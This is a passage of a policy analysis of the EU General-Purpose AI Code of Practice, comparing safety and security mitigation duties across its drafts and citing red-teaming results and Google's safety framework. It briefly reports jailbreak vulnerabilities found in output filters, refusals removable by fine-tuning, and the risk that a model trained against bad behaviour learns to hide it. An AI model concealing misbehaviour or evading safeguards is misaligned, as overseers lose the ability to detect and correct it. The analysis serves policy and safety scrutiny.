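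Two red-teaming results illustrate the other two points. Sharma and colleagues reported that over 3,000 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak against their prototype. Cunningham and colleagues later counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in a successor, four of which worked on every test question. The prototype was stricter and refused far more harmless requests, which may explain part of the difference, but red-teamers had also found new kinds of attack. A provider that relied on the first result for a year would have overestimated its protection.

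Appendix 3 also requires evaluators to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the provider's own risk scenarios could, so tests by amateurs are not enough if those scenarios include a well-funded group. Evaluators also need adequate time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified.

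### What the provider must report

Under point 2 of Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe all the safety mitigations the Signatory has implemented and their limitations. So although the eight examples are optional, the Signatory must disclose to the AI Office whatever mitigations it uses.

One limitation the Code gives as an example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour, so that it will avoid them, may make later instances harder to spot. The model might have stopped behaving badly or learned to hide it. An honest report would include this doubt alongside the improved test scores. A report on the filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested would presumably mention the remaining vulnerability and the narrow range of subjects covered.

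The same Measure requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The AI Office can use these samples to check whether answers the provider counted as refusals were actually refusals. Signatories must also outline any new or materially changed mitigations they plan for the models they will develop over the following six months.

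### Google's published framework

Google, a Signatory, published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework aims to identify capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional mitigations, detect when a model reaches them, and prepare mitigations in advance. These "critical capability levels" serve much the same purpose as the Code's systemic risk tiers. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that each level has its own mitigation approach and recommended level of security. The misuse risks the framework covers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

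According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Google staff develop safeguards in repeated rounds and then write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the case before the model becomes generally available. Google also acknowledges that some of its monitoring tools are still under development, the kind of limitation that Signatories are asked to report under Measure 7.3.

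Google DeepMind (2025) states that, as part of its standard development process, it also applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. This practice fits the lifecycle duty in Commitment 5. The company publishes evaluation results and mitigation plans for particular models in its safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards.

The public version of a framework need not be the one a company relies on for the Code. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and keeps its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Measure 10.2 requires Signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Signatories may leave out details that would help attackers or reveal sensitive commercial information,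 so the public may learn that a company filters its model's outputs but not how often the filter fails.

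## How the wording changed from the first draft to the final text

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wrote three drafts before the final text of July 2025. The European Commission published them as *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November 2024, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024, and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). At that point, the Commission expected the final Code in May.

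The safety commitment changed each time:

| Version | Duty | Standard | Mitigations listed | Risk target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, Measure 12 | Set out which mitigations go with which level of risk | "Proportionally necessary" | Three kinds | Below "intolerable", then minimised further |
| Second draft, Commitment 11 | Implement mitigations | Proportional to the risk and state-of-the-art | Six to consider | Acceptable |
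| Third draft, Commitment II.6 | Implement mitigations along the entire lifecycle | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | Seven examples | Acceptable, then lower "as appropriate" |
| Final text, Commitment 5 | Implement mitigations along the entire lifecycle | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust | Eight examples | Acceptable |

### From a written plan to a duty to act

In the first draft, Measure 12 covered both safety and security mitigations. Signatories would include in their frameworks a "mapping" from each level of risk to the mitigations it required. A provider might have written that it would filter outputs and vet users once a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon. Signatories mainly had to document their plans, although those plans had to cover mitigations they would actually implement.

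The second draft separated safety from security and made implementation itself the commitment, which tightened the text. The mapping became a smaller duty in the rules on frameworks. Under the third draft, a Framework had to describe the mitigations for each tier in as much detail as the science allowed, and the conditions under which they might fail. The final text is looser and requires only a "high-level description" of the mitigations, though Signatories must still report the limitations of their mitigations for each model.

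The first draft also allowed a provider that had decided not to proceed with a model to reverse that decision by improving its mitigations "or through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". In principle, a provider could have proceeded with a model if its benefits were large enough, despite a risk that would otherwise have stopped it.

The matching measure in the second draft has no such route, and under the final text a Signatory may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. This tightening probably matters more than any change of adjective, because it affects whether a dangerous model can reach the market. The second draft still encourages Signatories to consider the benefits they would lose by implementing a mitigation. The final text's recital on preserving useful biomedical capabilities reflects a similar concern.

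Two other changes mostly moved requirements around. The third draft added the phrase "along the entire model lifecycle" to the safety commitment, but the second draft already had a separate commitment on assessing and mitigating risk over the lifecycle. The third draft's safety commitment had a measure on responding to serious incidents with stronger mitigations. The final text moved that duty to Measure 1.2, which covers risk management as a whole.

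### From "state-of-the-art" to "appropriate"

Measure 12 of the first draft did not mention the state of the art. The second draft required state-of-the-art mitigations, which it defined as those that best reflected research, technology and experience. Signatories would strive for mitigations proportionate to the risk, using the most effective ones especially for the highest risk tiers, but they did not have to reduce every risk as far as possible. A simple filter could therefore have counted as state-of-the-art for a minor risk.

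The third draft moved the definition of "state-of-the-art" to the glossary. A method could qualify through "relevant industry consensus", such as an industry standard, or through AI Office guidance confirming that it reflected the forefront of research, technology and practical experience. Under a separate measure, mitigations still did not have to reduce all risks to the greatest extent.

The final text defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and the definition doesn't mention industry consensus or the AI Office. This made the term more demanding, but the safety commitment stopped using it at the same time.

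Replacing "state-of-the-art" with "appropriate" loosened the commitment, but less than the wording suggests. Suppose that in March 2025 the leading providers all agreed that a type of output filter was the best available. Their agreement could have made the filter "state-of-the-art" under the third draft. Under the final text, it would make the filter best practice, which can also count as "appropriate". The required level for a mitigation of this kind would therefore have stayed about the same.

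The larger loss is the AI Office's explicit role in settling the competing claims that worry Eder and colleagues. The definition no longer includes the AI Office's confirmation as one way to show that a method qualifies. The AI Office can still issue guidance, and under the final text's recitals, Signatories are to interpret the chapter in accordance with that guidance.

Dropping "proportionate" may have made the commitment slightly stricter. In all three drafts, the chairs explained that a measure proportionate to risk should be suitable, necessary, and not excessively burdensome for what it achieves. The final definition of "appropriate" includes only the first two requirements, so a provider cannot cite that definition to argue that an effective and necessary mitigation is too expensive.

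This argument is limited because the chairs used the three-part test to guide their own drafting and did not present it as a definition for Signatories. Proportionality also remains in recital (c) and in EU law generally.

The recital under which a less advanced method is enough if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk resembles a rule in the third draft. Under Measure II.4.4 of that draft, on testing models, a provider did not need a more sophisticated test if a simple but rigorous one conclusively ruled out a given level of risk. The final recital applies the idea to any "process, measure, methodology, method, or technique", which helps explain why the rule fits filters so awkwardly.

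### How far the risk must fall

In all three drafts, providers were expected to do more than bring risk down to the acceptable level. Under the first draft, frameworks were to describe how providers would minimise risk further once it was no longer intolerable. In the second, Commitment 13, on decisions to develop and release a model, required frameworks to set out when a provider would stop because its mitigations did not deal appropriately with risk already below the unacceptable level.

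In the third draft, the safety commitment itself called on Signatories to "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". Measure II.5.1 added a step to the release decision, requiring Signatories that had found the risk acceptable to then determine whether the remaining risk warranted additional mitigation.

Neither provision is in the final text. In the earlier worked example, a provider accepted at most 1 dangerous answer per 1,000 attempts, and two filters brought the rate to 0.6, including the safety margin. If a cheap third filter would halve the remaining rate, the third draft would have required the provider to consider whether the remaining risk justified adding it. Commitment 5 has no such requirement, so the provider can stop at two filters.

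This is the clearest loosening in the drafting history. The words "as appropriate" left providers much discretion, so the old duty might not have led to many extra mitigations, but it did require providers to consider whether more were appropriate. The closest provision in the final text is Measure 1.2, which requires Signatories to keep implementing mitigations in response to what they learn from continuous assessment but does not require them to reduce a risk they have already found acceptable.

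The removal also makes the definition of "acceptable" more important, and the chairs relaxed the rules for defining it too. The second draft required systemic risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The chairs dropped this requirement in the third draft because it contradicted letting Signatories define tiers in different ways. A common scale would have made it much easier to tell whether one provider's limits were more lenient than another's.

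The third draft still required acceptance criteria to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, or with AI Office guidance where available. It also required providers to define, for each of the main risks, at least one tier they considered unacceptable, particularly without mitigations. The final text still requires a tier that the model has not reached, but providers no longer have to designate any tier as unacceptable.

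One change, by contrast, made the commitment stricter. In the third draft, mitigations were meant "to reduce" risks to acceptable levels, while the final text commits providers "to ensure" that risks are acceptable. The final wording makes it somewhat harder for a provider to defend itself by showing that it tried to reduce the risks.

### The list of examples and the requirement of robustness

The first draft listed three kinds of safety mitigation: changes to the model's behaviour, safeguards around the model, and tools for other actors. Some respondents to this draft asked for more detail about which mitigations the Code required. In response, the second draft listed six that Signatories were "encouraged to consider". It added training-data filtering, restricted access and quantitative safety guarantees, and described safeguards more specifically as monitoring and filtering.

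The chairs said they decided against making the list compulsory because few technical mitigations were established and known to work, and a fixed set might become outdated or "actively counterproductive". They preferred an outcome-based approach, in which providers commit to mitigations that match the risk a model poses.

This reasoning holds up fairly well. The filters that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026 needed far less compute than the earlier design they replaced, and a rule written around the earlier design could have discouraged the switch. But an outcome-based duty works only if someone measures the outcome properly and sets a sensible target.

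The third draft strengthened the duty to take effective measures: Signatories "shall" implement mitigations as necessary, "such as" the ones on the list. The chairs still described the new entries on the list as optional. The seventh entry, on safe ecosystems of AI agents, was new and mentioned reputation systems, communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. The final text replaces reputation systems with ways of identifying models.

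Only the final text includes the eighth entry, on emerging mitigations, and the reference to written reasoning that does not match how a model reached its answer. These additions do not change how strict the requirement is, because a Signatory could already use methods not on the list. They may make it easier for a provider to justify relying on newer techniques.

The wording on staged release changed more. The second draft required Signatories to set out whether and how they would stage deployment. The third required them to use best efforts to proceed in stages, as necessary, and suggested six practices, including setting criteria for moving from one stage to the next and keeping the ability to restrict access. In the final text, staging is one of the eight optional examples, so a provider whose risk is acceptable can release a model to everyone at once without trying a narrower release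 first.

The main addition in the final text is Measure 5.1's requirement that safety mitigations withstand attack. The third draft's safety commitment had no such requirement. That draft did commit Signatories to considering the effectiveness and robustness of their mitigations as part of risk analysis, and it listed "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of risk.

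Suppose a provider trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but a customer can remove the refusals with an hour of fine-tuning. Under the third draft, the provider had to account for this weakness when estimating the risk. Under the final text, the refusal training itself may also fail to meet Measure 5.1. The practical difference may be modest, because an honest provider would already have estimated that the training reduced the risk very little. But the change gives the AI Office a second, more direct objection, which is useful when a provider's risk estimate is hard to check.

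From the first draft onwards, the chairs recognised in their drafting principles that measures might need to differ depending on how a model is distributed. The second and third drafts added that providers have different tools available when they release a model's parameters freely. The final text turned this principle for the drafters into a requirement that Signatories take the model's "release and distribution strategy" into account when they choose mitigations.

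### A different path for security

The security commitment started from the same Measure 12 but developed differently. In the first draft, the chairs asked respondents which cybersecurity standards should apply. The second draft specified protection in line with SL3, the third security level on a scale from the American research organisation RAND. The aim was to stop well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers, as well as insiders, from obtaining a model's unreleased parameters. The draft also contained long lists of measures that Signatories would have to include.

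Respondents objected that this was too prescriptive, so in the third draft the chairs turned the specific measures into illustrative examples but kept SL3 "or equivalent" as the minimum. Providers that foresaw attacks by more capable adversaries would have to aim for SL4.

The final text partly reverses this by having Signatories set their own Security Goal and citing RAND's report only as an example of guidance they might compare themselves with. But it adds an appendix of security mitigations that Signatories must implement or match, so the chairs applied the outcome-based approach less fully to security than to safety.

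Signatories can set their own Security Goal, but it must cover at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the latter as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Removing SL3 from the commitment therefore did not necessarily lower the required protection. The final text more clearly loosened the commitment by exempting models less capable than one the public can already download, an exemption that the third draft's security commitment did not have.

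No version of the safety commitment has a comparable benchmark. The security glossary specifies roughly how many intruders a provider must keep out and their time and budget, but Measure 5.1 gives no such figures for people trying to jailbreak a model. The nearest equivalent is in the rules on testing, which link the skill required of evaluators to that of the attackers in the provider's own risk scenarios. A similar profile for jailbreakers would have made "sufficiently robust" easier to apply, and the chairs could have written one without prescribing a particular filter, as the security glossary shows.

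### What stakeholders asked for

The consultation before the first draft drew 427 submissions, and the surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs used explanatory boxes in the drafts to describe how they had responded, but they usually referred to "stakeholder feedback" without saying whether it came from companies or civil society.

The drafters' explanations show that the final text follows some requests only in part. Respondents who wanted more detail about safety mitigations got a longer list, but the mitigations on it are not mandatory. After criticism that the security rules were prescriptive, the third draft made them more flexible, but the final text added a detailed appendix.

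In the third draft, the chairs reported that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", thought the second draft's framework reviews would create too much work for too little benefit. In response, the chairs dropped the separate review of whether a provider had adhered to its framework.

The chairs also removed numerical targets. The second draft had suggested, for instance, that Signatories use at least three forms of monitoring for 75 percent of their highest-tier risks. The chairs judged such targets inflexible and open to gaming, since a provider could add a useless third form of monitoring to reach the number. The second draft set no such targets for safety mitigations, so removing them did not change the safety mitigations commitment.

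The last round of changes is harder to explain. The final text has no boxes on changes, and the chairs' closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without linking them to particular words. Industry pressure may have contributed to the removal of the duty to reduce risk further, but the order of events does not prove it. The same round also added a robustness requirement, which made the commitment more demanding.

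In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, acknowledged that the chairs had streamlined the safety and security measures but said the Code was still too prescriptive and broader than the Act. A group of European lawmakers, by contrast, complained that the Code narrowed the Act's scope. They also objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the European Parliament had no say on its "significant changes".
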